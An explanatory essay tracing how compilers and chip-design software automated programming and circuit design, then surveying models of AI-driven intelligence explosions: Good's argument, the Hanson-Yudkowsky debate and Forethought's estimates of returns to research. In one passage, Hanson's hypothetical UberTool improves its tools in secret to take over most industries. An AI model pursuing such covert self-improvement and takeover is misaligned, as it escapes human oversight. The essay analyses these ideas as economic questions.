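Some evidence from programmers' own experience at first seems to challenge Brooks. *Yannis's Law* (2003), a short web page, proposes that programmer productivity doubles every six years. Its evidence is a small exercise that the software researcher Parnas set in 1972. The program takes a list of lines, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. Parnas thought a good programmer could write it in a week or two, and the 2003 page puts the time at an hour or two. That is a speedup of about 40 times in 31 years.

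The two claims are compatible. A factor of 40 in 31 years is a little over threefold per decade, and the page attributes it to a combination of developments, including reusable software, better languages, better education and faster machines. Parnas had also already specified exactly what the program should do, so most of the essential work was done before timing began. This made the exercise unusually favourable to tools.

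Brooks wrote that the hard part of building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". His limit applies to tools that take over accidental work, so a tool that did some of the design would not be subject to it. He recommended buying existing programs where possible, which spares the buyer both the design and the coding. He did not expect the artificial intelligence of the 1980s to help much.

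### What "automatic programming" meant

Parnas had come to a similar view a year earlier, in 1985, while arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for the US government's planned missile defence system. Some people hoped that computers would write it, but Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had.

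Parnas's oldest example of automatic programming was a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who asked whether it was feasible and decided that it was. Programmers then entered programs by punching holes in paper tape. In Gorn's system they would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Such a system is now called an assembler, and most programmers would regard using one as the most laborious way to write a program. Later, "automatic programming" referred to compilers for languages like FORTRAN. Parnas did not think the next version would be any different, because if people have to describe the steps the computer should follow, they are still programming.

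*Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, from the research institute SRI, observes that assemblers, compilers and optimisers had been taking over programming tasks from people, but that programmers still designed the algorithms (the methods that programs follow). According to the paper, it seems inevitable that computers will eventually take over that task too.

### More programmers

Meanwhile, the number of people who called themselves programmers grew. According to Haldar, high-level languages greatly increased demand for them. In the 1940s and early 1950s, programmers were a small group, often trained in mathematics or electrical engineering. FORTRAN allowed scientists and engineers to write their own programs. COBOL, a language for business, allowed companies to train people who knew accounting or stock control to write useful programs within a few months.

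Programmers also spent less time on memory addresses and more on analysing problems and designing programs, and "analyst" became a common part of job titles in the 1960s. Haldar mentions a manager who said in 1963 that, with COBOL, he valued employees who understood the business and could structure a program clearly. In a 1965 briefing for managers, Honeywell admitted that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still write more efficient code than a COBOL compiler, but asked how many such people the average computing centre could find, or needed.

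Haldar gives no employment figures, so this account supports the direction of the change but not its size. For the profession to grow at all, demand for software had to rise faster than programmers' productivity. Suppose a company's ten programmers write ten programs a year, and a compiler makes each of them five times as productive. Two people can now write the ten programs. All ten keep their jobs only if the company wants fifty programs a year, and it hires more people only if it wants more than fifty.

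Businesses found many more things to automate, and General Motors had noticed early on that people used FORTRAN to attempt larger programs. But much of the labour that compilers saved went into software that did not help produce better computing tools, such as payroll programs.

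## From the 1970s: software takes over the detailed design of chips

Some of the chips designed with software become the processors that run the software's next version. Little chip design software existed in the early 1970s. At companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild, engineers worked out a circuit with pencil and paper, and draftsmen turned it into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire as overlapping shapes. People then cut the shapes out of rubylith, a red plastic film, to make the masks, the stencils factories use to print patterns on silicon. To check a layout, they pinned a large plot of it to the wall and looked for mistakes, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002).

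Chip designers first used computers to store their drawings. Technicians traced a paper layout with a handheld device that entered the coordinates of each shape into a database, so they could make corrections without cutting new film. Automation started with the masks, which had the most objects to keep track of, and then moved to higher levels of design. In the 1980s software began to place and wire the parts of a circuit, and soon afterwards to choose the parts.

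### One small circuit through the flow

By the late 1980s these programs formed a standard sequence. Its main steps were still in use in 2001, when Bryant, Cheng and colleagues described the sequence in *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI*.

Suppose a machine has three temperature sensors, a, b and c. Each sends a 1 if it is too hot and a 0 otherwise. An alarm should go off when at least two sensors send a 1, so that one faulty sensor cannot trigger it. An engineer writes this in Verilog, a hardware description language:

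```
always @(posedge clk)
  alarm <= (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c);
```

The symbol & means "and", and | means "or". The first line ties the circuit to the chip's clock, a signal that ticks at regular intervals. Between ticks the gates compute a new value, and at each tick a small memory cell called a register stores it. Engineers call this style of description register-transfer level, or RTL.

Logic synthesis turns the description into gates. A direct translation of the formula needs three AND gates and two OR gates. The software can rewrite it as (a & b) | (c & (a | b)), which needs only four gates. It also has to choose gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made designs whose size and speed are known. Libraries usually include NAND gates, which output a 0 only when all their inputs are 1. A two-input NAND takes four transistors, while a two-input AND or OR takes six. Three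 two-input NANDs feeding one three-input NAND compute the same alarm signal with 18 transistors, compared with 24 for the four-gate version. The result is a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them.

Placement gives each gate a position. The four NANDs and the register could go in a row of five places, one unit apart. Each of the first three NANDs needs a wire to the fourth, and the fourth needs a wire to the register. If the cells stand in that order, the wires have a total length of 7 units. Putting the fourth NAND in the middle of the row reduces the total to 6, the shortest possible.

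Five cells can be arranged in 120 orders, so a computer can try them all. Twenty cells have about 2.4 billion billion orders, and real blocks have thousands or millions of cells. TimberWolf, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that Intel used in the 1980s, therefore worked by simulated annealing. It moved cells at random and kept the moves that shortened the wires. Early in the run it also kept some moves that lengthened them, which helped it escape mediocre arrangements.

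Routing then gives each wire a path. Two wires that cross on the same layer of metal would short-circuit, so the software spreads the wires over several layers and connects the layers where necessary.

A timing check adds up the delays along each path between registers. Suppose a sensor's value takes 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to leave its register, 20 to pass through the first NAND, 15 to travel along the wire, 30 to pass through the second NAND and 10 to reach the alarm register. The alarm register also needs a steady input for the last 25 picoseconds before the clock ticks, so the total is 140. If the clock ticks two billion times a second, there are 500 picoseconds between ticks, and the circuit is fast enough. But if the register for sensor c is on the far side of the chip and its wire adds 400 picoseconds, the total is 540, and the alarm register may store the wrong value.

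The software can fix this by moving cells, using stronger gates or adding amplifiers along the wire. Any of these changes can slow down another path, so the software has to check the timing again. Synthesis also has to choose gates before anyone knows how long the wires will be, and the wire lengths depend partly on which gates it chooses. Estimates of wire length were good enough while most of the delay was in the gates. As transistors shrank, wires accounted for more of the delay and the estimates failed, so toolmakers began to combine synthesis with placement.

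Bryant and colleagues sum up verification in two questions. The first is "Did I actually get what I designed?", which software can largely answer. One program proves that the netlist computes the same function as the Verilog, and others check the layout against the netlist and the factory's rules, such as how close together two wires may be. The second is "Did I actually design what I wanted?" If the alarm should have gone off only when all three sensors were hot, every step above would still succeed but the chip would be wrong, just as a FORTRAN compiler would correctly translate a program that used the wrong prices.

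Engineers look for such mistakes mainly by simulating the design and checking whether it behaves as intended. The alarm has only eight combinations of inputs, but a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴. A computer that simulated 100 billion combinations per second would need almost six years to test them all. Engineers therefore choose a sample, often at random with a bias towards difficult cases, and cannot reliably tell when they have tested enough.

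In the example, people also chose the rule of two sensors out of three, the clock speed, and the library. For a processor, they also decide which instructions it offers, how many it handles at once, how much on-chip memory it has, and roughly where the large blocks go.

### When IBM and Intel handed over the work

*EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) dates the company's first automatic placement to the mid-1960s. By 1972 IBM had a fully automated system for placing and wiring the parts of its mainframes, whose chips then had fewer than 1,000 gates. Logic synthesis went into production in 1982. Its developers had noticed that the logic engineers designed by hand was not optimal, so the software's logic only had to meet the same requirements for speed, area and ease of testing. The FORTRAN group had similarly judged its compiler against good hand coders.

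IBM probably automated a smaller share of the design work on its fastest processors in the late 1990s than on its mainframe chips a decade earlier. The mainframe chips had regular layouts that suited a highly automated system. In the 1990s IBM's processor teams were competing on clock speed and put more emphasis on custom circuits, so the company wrote new tools to analyse and tune transistors that people had designed.

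*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* is an account by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who ran the projects. Engineers drew the circuits of Intel's first microprocessor (1971, 2,300 transistors) by hand. For the 286 (1982, 134,000 transistors), the team first wrote a program that modelled the chip's behaviour, and engineers then translated it into gates and transistors by hand.

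On the 386 (1985, 275,000 transistors), Intel used software from Berkeley to synthesise and lay out much of the control logic, the irregular circuits that control the rest of the chip. People still designed the data path (where the arithmetic happens), the external connections and a few large regular blocks. For the 486 (1989, 1.2 million transistors), software did every step from the RTL description to the layout, but again only for control logic. On the Pentium (1993, 3.1 million transistors), control logic was "no longer a problem", and the bottleneck was the data path, which people still converted into circuits by hand.

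Gelsinger and colleagues do not give a percentage for any of these chips, and one would be hard to interpret. The 486 had 8 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which at the usual six transistors per bit is about 390,000 transistors, or a third of the total. Designers work out one memory cell in detail and then repeat it thousands of times, so a percentage based on transistors would depend heavily on whether the copies counted as automated, as designed by hand, or not at all.

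Many designers resisted the change because they did not want to give up control of the details, much as programmers had resisted FORTRAN. Intel's teams argued over the standard cell library because each project wanted its own cells. Gelsinger and colleagues write that synthesis turned logic designers into programmers.

By 2001, according to Bryant and colleagues, most transistors were designed using some version of the standard flow. In a university lecture, *Design Complexity and Need for EDA*, Raghunathan says that engineers now use design software for virtually all chips and that only the simplest could be designed by hand.

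### The gap that was supposed to open

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that design was automating too slowly. SEMATECH, a consortium of chip manufacturers, estimated that the number of transistors available on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number an engineer could design was growing by only 21%. Raghunathan reproduces the consortium's table, which assumes each chip takes three years to design. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

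| Year | Transistors per chip | Engineers | Staff cost | Transistors per engineer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 13 million | 210 | $90 million | 21,000 |
| 1998 | 20 million | 270 | $120 million | 25,000 |
| 1999 | 32 million | 360 | $160 million | 30,000 |
| 2002 | 130 million | 800 | $360 million | 54,000 |

The team sizes follow from the two growth rates, so they are not separate evidence of a problem. If the work grows by 58% a year and each person's output by 21%, the team has to grow by about 31% a year. At that rate, a single chip would have needed nearly 100,000 engineers by 2020.

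The predicted design productivity gap did not appear. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, reporting on a 2020 industry survey, describes larger designs, shorter design times and essentially flat team sizes. Foster, a verification specialist, had already given a talk titled *Why the design productivity gap never happened* in 2013.

Semiconductor Engineering credits better tools and the reuse of finished blocks, which many companies buy from outside suppliers. Reuse also weakens SEMATECH's comparison. The 58% was growth in the number of transistors a factory could print, and engineers do not have to design each one from scratch. A chip with four identical processors has about four times as many transistors as a chip with one, but takes much less than four times as much work to design.

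### What chips would have cost without the tools

The most ambitious attempt to measure what design software contributed was a cost model in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that the chip industry drew up jointly. The roadmap's design chapter, *Design* (2001), introduced the model, and the industry updated it until 2013.

The model divides the number of gates in a chip by the number that one designer can complete in a year. It then multiplies the result by the yearly cost of a designer, including salary, overheads and software licences. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest supplied the productivity figures. They start at 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and rise with each new tool or method. ITRS's *Design* (2011) gives this list:

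| Year | New tool or method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | (starting point) | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run automatic placement and routing themselves | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block from description to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from synthesis to layout | 91,000 |
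| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above RTL | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks with over a million gates | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 |

The 2001 edition applied the model to a chip for a handheld organiser with 3 million gates. At 91,000 gates per designer per year, the chip needs 33 designer-years. A designer cost about $460,000 a year by then, so the total is about $15 million. To estimate the cost without the new tools, the model uses the 1990 productivity of 4,000 gates per designer per year, which gives 750 designer-years and about $342 million. By 2011 the example chip had 48.9 million gates, and the estimates were $25.7 million with the new tools and $7.7 billion without them.

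The ratio between the two costs equals the ratio between the two productivity figures, which is 300 for 2011. On this model, designers needed one three-hundredth of the labour that the methods of 1990 would have required, a saving of 99.7%. There are several reasons to be careful with this result, although it looks like strong evidence for near-total automation.

Much of the gain comes from copying designs, which is not automation in the usual sense. The four rows for reuse and identical processors together account for a factor of 37, and the other five for a factor of about 8. Reusing a block saves labour because somebody has already designed it, and repeating a processor saves labour because it has to be designed only once. Both also depend on software that can fit the blocks together, so copying and automation are not fully separate.

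The figures after 2001 also look more like forecasts than measurements. The 2001 edition predicted gains of 37.5% for 2003, from an "intelligent testbench", and 60% for 2005. Ten years later the roadmap listed exactly the same gains for those years as already achieved, but under different names. It now listed the intelligent testbench for 2012, again with a gain of 37.5%. A Japanese working group estimated that designers in 1999 completed 360,000 gates of new logic a year, over six times the model's figure.

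The estimate also depends heavily on the year in which progress is assumed to have stopped. Kahng, Lee and Li, in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, cite the 2013 edition, which assumed 2000 instead of 1990 and gave a hypothetical cost of $1 billion, against an actual cost of about $45 million. Also, no company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable device. Without the tools, companies would have built simpler chips or done more in software, so the difference between the hypothetical and actual costs does not measure money saved.

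Kahng and colleagues also ran a more direct test, similar to compiling one program with old and new compilers. They ran three small designs through versions of a leading placement and routing program released between 2010 and 2015. On an older manufacturing process, the 2010 version's layouts used 13% more wire and 9% more power than the 2015 version's, an improvement of at most a few percent a year. On a newer process, the two oldest versions could not finish one of the designs and left thousands of violations of the factory's rules. Much of the progress in design software thus went into keeping up with changes in manufacturing.

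The total cost of designing the most advanced chips has risen despite the tools. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated in 2018 that designing a chip for the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing would cost more than $500 million, about ten times its figure for the 28-nanometre generation. Both figures include software as well as hardware.

### Verification becomes the larger job

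As software took over layout, people spent more of their time checking whether they had designed the right thing. According to the 2001 roadmap, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. Across the industry, Siemens' *The 2018 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found only slightly more verification engineers than designers on the average project, a significant change since 2007.

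Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the latest survey in this series, covers 604 participants and found that verification takes up roughly half of project time. Most projects were behind schedule. Siemens reported that only 5% of those working on custom chips got a working chip from the first round of manufacturing, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in the problem, and the respondents may differ from one survey to the next. Still, a fall of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation is taking over the remaining work, even though over 80% of participants were already using AI for some of their verification (Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 2026).

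A likely reason is that chips now do more things at once. Errors tend to appear when several parts of a chip interact in an unusual order, and the number of possible orders grows much faster than the number of parts. Bahar, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities*, called verifying designs with billions of transistors a grand challenge and noted that a chip's software team is often larger than its hardware team.

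### Chips that help design the next chips

Intel's engineers designed the 486 on computers with 386 processors, and the Pentium on computers with 486 processors. IBM simulated its new processors on its own workstations and on special machines it built for the purpose, one of them from its own chips. Raghunathan's lecture summarizes this process as a joke program that designs the next generation of chips on today's computers and repeats forever.

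This feedback loop is tighter than the one in self-hosting compilers, where the gain stopped after one round. Each generation of processors made the design software run faster, and Gelsinger and colleagues attribute a very significant gain in productivity since the 1990s to the additional computing power.

But the software also had more to do each time. When the number of gates doubles, even efficient design methods take somewhat more than twice as long, and some methods take four times as long. Suppose a new computer is twice as fast and the next chip has two million gates instead of one million. The larger chip then uses up all the extra speed. A program whose running time is proportional to N log N, where N is the number of gates, takes about 5% longer than it did for the previous chip, and a program whose running time is proportional to N² takes twice as long.

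Larger designs were much slower to simulate. On one type of IBM workstation in the late 1990s, a model of a processor with one million transistors ran at 350 clock cycles a second. A model of a system with eight newer processors, 128 million transistors in all, ran at 10. At that speed, simulating one second of a 200-megahertz machine would take more than seven months. IBM spread the work over hundreds or thousands of workstations and could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend, or five seconds of real operation. At Intel, simulation of RTL descriptions used more than 80% of the computing resources.

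Finding the best layout gets harder even faster. Going from 20 cells to 21 multiplies the number of possible orders by 21, so a computer twice as fast cannot try every order for even one more cell in the same time. Bryant and colleagues consider this perhaps the only fundamental limit on design software. For some design problems, no fast method can even guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one unless P equals NP. P equalling NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists expect.

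This limit probably slowed the loop less than it might seem. Design software only needed to produce layouts at least as good as an engineer's, and approximate methods kept improving. The existence of a best layout matters more for a loop. Once the wires in the alarm circuit have a total length of 6 units, more computing can't make them shorter. Design software has less left to gain as its layouts approach the best possible one, just as a compiler does once it has removed most of the waste from a program.

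Design software determines where the transistors go, but physics, materials and factory equipment limit how small they can be. A new generation of manufacturing technology arrived roughly every two years, and by 2001 a new plant cost $2–3 billion. Even if engineers could have designed chips instantly, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown only as fast as manufacturing allowed.

Designers did not always use all the density that manufacturing allowed. Each new generation could in principle fit twice as many transistors into the same area, but from 2007 the leading products fit only 1.6 times as many, according to Kahng and colleagues. Over three generations, that multiplies density by about 4 instead of 8. Better design software could recover some of the difference, but this would be a one-time gain because manufacturing would still limit density.

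The best evidence on how much effort the whole process took comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which estimates how many researchers it takes to keep Moore's law going. The paper treats the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip as the output of research. This rate stayed at about 35% a year, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. To measure the input, the paper divides the total research and development spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the average pay of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

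Between 1971 and 2014 the industry's research effort rose by a factor of 18 while the growth rate stayed the same. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to growth in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of nearly 7% a year. The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the doubling time of its chips constant.

The researchers of 2014 had far better design software than those of 1971, and computers thousands of times as fast. The calculation already includes whatever these tools contributed, and the industry still needed 18 times the effort. The estimate does not separate spending on design from spending on manufacturing. It also counts money for developing individual products, and chip companies sold many more of them in 2014, so it may overstate the effort Moore's law required.

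The result also depends on measuring output as percentage growth. A doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in 1971 and billions in 2014. Measured in transistors, output per researcher was far higher in 2014. But percentage growth is the right measure for the question of a research explosion, because it determines the doubling time. In the chip industry, the doubling time stayed about the same for four decades, and only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

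## 2008 to 2026: models of when automated research runs away

If computers could do the work of chip researchers, each generation of chips would supply extra research effort for the next, and progress might speed up on its own. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the general idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so it could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

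The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes this passage and treats its conclusion as an open problem. Good's argument implies that improvements would follow one another, but it does not establish how large they would be. If each one is much smaller than the last, progress slows to a stop.

### Tools that improve tools

In November 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate in blog posts, which they collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very rapidly.

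Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve one another, in secret, until it can take over most industries. Real companies already use tools to make better tools, and Hanson agreed that this contributes to growth. But such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Hanson counted at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

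The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

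Yudkowsky replied that "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". People still did most of the work, and he guessed that computers made them about 10% better at it. Hanson doubted that the gain was so small, even for creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the share of the gain that goes into making still better tools matters, so faster office work does not count.

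Yudkowsky also discussed compilers that compile themselves. Normally they speed up only once, as in GCC's three-stage build. But he noticed a possible exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. A faster version would find more optimisations in the same time and so produce a still faster version. If the first round made the compiler 20% faster and each later round added a fifth of the previous gain, the total would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and so on towards a limit of 25%.

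Yudkowsky called this ratio *k*, after nuclear physicists' name for the number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor leads to. For the compiler, *k* is 0.2. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons levelled off after each adjustment while *k* was slightly below 1. When *k* reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to improving itself than any compiler. It worked with rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and could apply them to the rules themselves, including the rules for changing rules. Eurisko won a war-game championship and also worked on chip design. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the program was far worse than a person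 at finding improvements, so rewriting its own rules helped it little.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compared a self-optimising compiler to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. Compound growth requires reinvesting the interest. Chips were a harder case, because engineers do use them to design their successors. To test whether chip progress compounded in this way, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018. Yudkowsky expected little change in either case, with chips perhaps doubling every 17 or 19 months instead of every 18.

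In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel employee disagreed. The commenter estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, engineers could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster, because so much of the work was simulation, and would also have tried more radical designs. But developing a new manufacturing process involves many physical experiments, and faster computers would not speed up most of these. The commenter conservatively assumed no gain in manufacturing, so the number of transistors on a chip would stay the same. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

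The estimate is one person's recollection, but it fits Intel's account of how much simulation its designs needed. It suggests the feedback was strong in design and weak in manufacturing.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers and the rest of the economy were software running on Intel's chips, and that robots kept pace with them. If chips double in speed every 18 months of the engineers' own time, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would happen within 36 months if physical limits did not stop them first. Yudkowsky did not consider this realistic, and used it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them.

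These examples reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson thought that people should forecast a new kind of growth from the nearest past cases, because untested theories about the distant future are too easy to invent. Yudkowsky cited the economist Robert Lucas's principle that a trend measured under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change. The trend in chips comes from a period when human researchers worked at a constant speed, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the researchers got faster too.

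The same objection applies to compilers and chip design software, which show what happens when people get better tools. Drawing conclusions about AI from them requires separating what would stay the same, such as how quickly improvements become harder to find, from what AI would change.

### A model with a threshold

A simple model of growth does this with three numbers. Let S be the level of technology, such as the speed of computers, and let E be the amount of effective research effort, meaning the work of people and their tools together. In suitable units:

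growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The examples below use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which are only illustrative. Nobody has measured either exponent for compilers. With these values, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 50%, and doubling the level of technology lowers it by about 30%.

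Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and a new tool makes them ten times as productive, once. The growth rate roughly quadruples, since 10^0.6 is about 4. It then falls as the remaining improvements get harder, and is back where it started by the time S is 16 times as high. If the number of researchers is growing steadily, the growth rate also returns to its old level, but the tool leaves technology about 16 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

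The outcome can be different if the tool improves along with the technology it helps to create. Let E = S^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly better technology feeds back into research. If ε is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the effective research effort. If ε is 0.1, it raises the effort by only 7%. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

growth rate of S = S^(ελ − β)

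Growth accelerates only if ελ is greater than β. With the illustrative numbers, ε has to exceed 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

The table compares several values of ε. In the middle column the number of people is fixed and the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column the number of people doubles every ten years, and the doubling time settles at a constant value. Each doubling of S then requires 2^(β/λ) times as much effort as the one before. Better tools supply a factor of 2^ε and additional people supply the rest, which takes 10 × (β/λ − ε) years.

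| ε | Successive doublings with a fixed number of people, in months | Doubling time if the number of people doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 8.3 years |
| 0.1 (bounded tool) | 12, 16, 22, 30 | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 12.0, 12.2, 12.3, 12.5 | 4 months |
| 1 (full replacement of researchers) | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | none, as it keeps shrinking |

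With ε = 0.1, progress slows almost as much as it would with no feedback. With ε = 1, it accelerates without any help from people, though gradually at first. The first ten doublings take about seven and a half years, and by then a doubling takes six months.

Yudkowsky expected that a process that improves itself would either stall or explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right balance between feedback and difficulty. In the model, this is true when no people are involved, but close to the balance the speed changes so slowly that the difference could take years to notice. If people keep joining the effort, every value of ε below the threshold gives steady growth, which can be very fast. At ε = 0.8, technology doubles every four months.

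The chip industry doubled its research effort about every ten years, while its chips improved twofold every two. In the model, this means that β/λ was greater than ε by 0.2. These growth rates don't determine how strong the feedback was, because they fit both an industry in which improvements were easy to find and tools contributed nothing (β/λ = 0.2, ε = 0) and one in which improvements were hard to find and tools did most of the extra research work (β/λ = 0.9, ε = 0.7). Yudkowsky tried to distinguish such cases with his thought experiment about the computers of 1998 and 2018.

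### A share near 100% with almost no feedback

The programmer in the first section's example spent 70 of 100 hours writing machine instructions. Suppose a compiler does this part in one hour. The job then takes 31 hours, so the programmer can do about 3.2 times as much work. The automation share, measured in machine instructions, is 100%.

If the computer becomes twice as fast, the compiler needs half an hour, and the job takes 30.5 hours instead of 31. Output rises by 1.6%, so ε is about 0.02. If the computer's speed doubles again, ε is about 0.01. These estimates overstate the compiler's effect because they assume that all the programs help to build better computers, but many of them handled payrolls.

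The compiler's arrival was a large one-off gain, like the tenfold tool, and the feedback after it was close to zero. As long as machines do the same tasks, ε is roughly the fraction of total time that people spend waiting for the machine. This was tiny for a compiler that took an hour out of 31, and much larger for an Intel team that needed huge simulations to check its design. Better computers would raise ε for the programmer only if they took over some of the other 30 hours of work, such as finding mistakes. Compilers would write 100% of the instructions either way.

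### Estimates of the returns to research

Most of the recent work on the threshold concerns AI software, meaning everything in AI development except the hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, considers AI that can do all software research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

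Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the number of doublings would become infinite after eight months if nothing else intervened. Doublings speed up if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slow down if each needs more.

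The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times the software doubles each time the cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the model above, ε is 1 when researchers are fully replaced, so *r* is λ/β. The illustrative numbers give 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast a field has improved with how fast its research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson use several estimates of this kind from the research group Epoch:

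| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Learning games from less data (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the most relevant case does not rule out a value below 1. The estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the toy example depends on the computing power needed to run one.

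Eth and Davidson calculate an *r* of about 4 for algorithms in general. Efficiency improved by 28% a year in the median class of algorithms, while the number of people in US programming jobs grew by about 7% a year. They rightly advise particular caution with this estimate, because most programmers do not invent algorithms. The number of programming jobs rose about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, well after compilers had taken over the writing of machine code.

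Forethought's final estimate depends heavily on judgement. Eth and Davidson raise the measured values because some kinds of software improvement multiply each other and because the measurements miss new capabilities. Each adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, and together they give a best guess of 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software research had a growing supply of chips for experiments and their scenario does not. The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and the adjustments are about as large as the range is wide.

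Hardware has a higher *r* than any of these estimates for AI software. Eth and Davidson cite a value of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think both may be somewhat too high. The chip industry's five doublings for each doubling of research effort also give 5. A high *r* leads to an explosion only if the technology also supplies the research effort. Chips had returns far above 1 for decades without running away because people supplied most of that effort, and their number did not depend on how good the chips were.

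The rising difficulty of chip research would hardly matter if all the work sped up along with the chips. In Yudkowsky's story of engineers running on their own chips, with an *r* of 5, λ = 1 and a fixed number of engineers, successive doublings of chip speed would take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, instead of 18, 9 and 4.5. The story's least realistic assumption is that factories and laboratories speed up along with the engineers.

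Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. If full automation cuts software's doubling time to 30 days and *r* is 0.7, successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare very roughly to AI's current yearly progress from all sources. With an *r* of 3, the doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

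Forethought extended the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The paper uses the growth equation given above, with the exponent α (alpha) in place of ε, so *r* is λα/β. It adds an immediate jump in speed when full automation arrives. It assumes that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, which multiplies the labour by 900. It estimates that software progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The paper also adds a ceiling on how good software can get, which it estimates at between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency. As software approaches the ceiling, *r* falls to zero.

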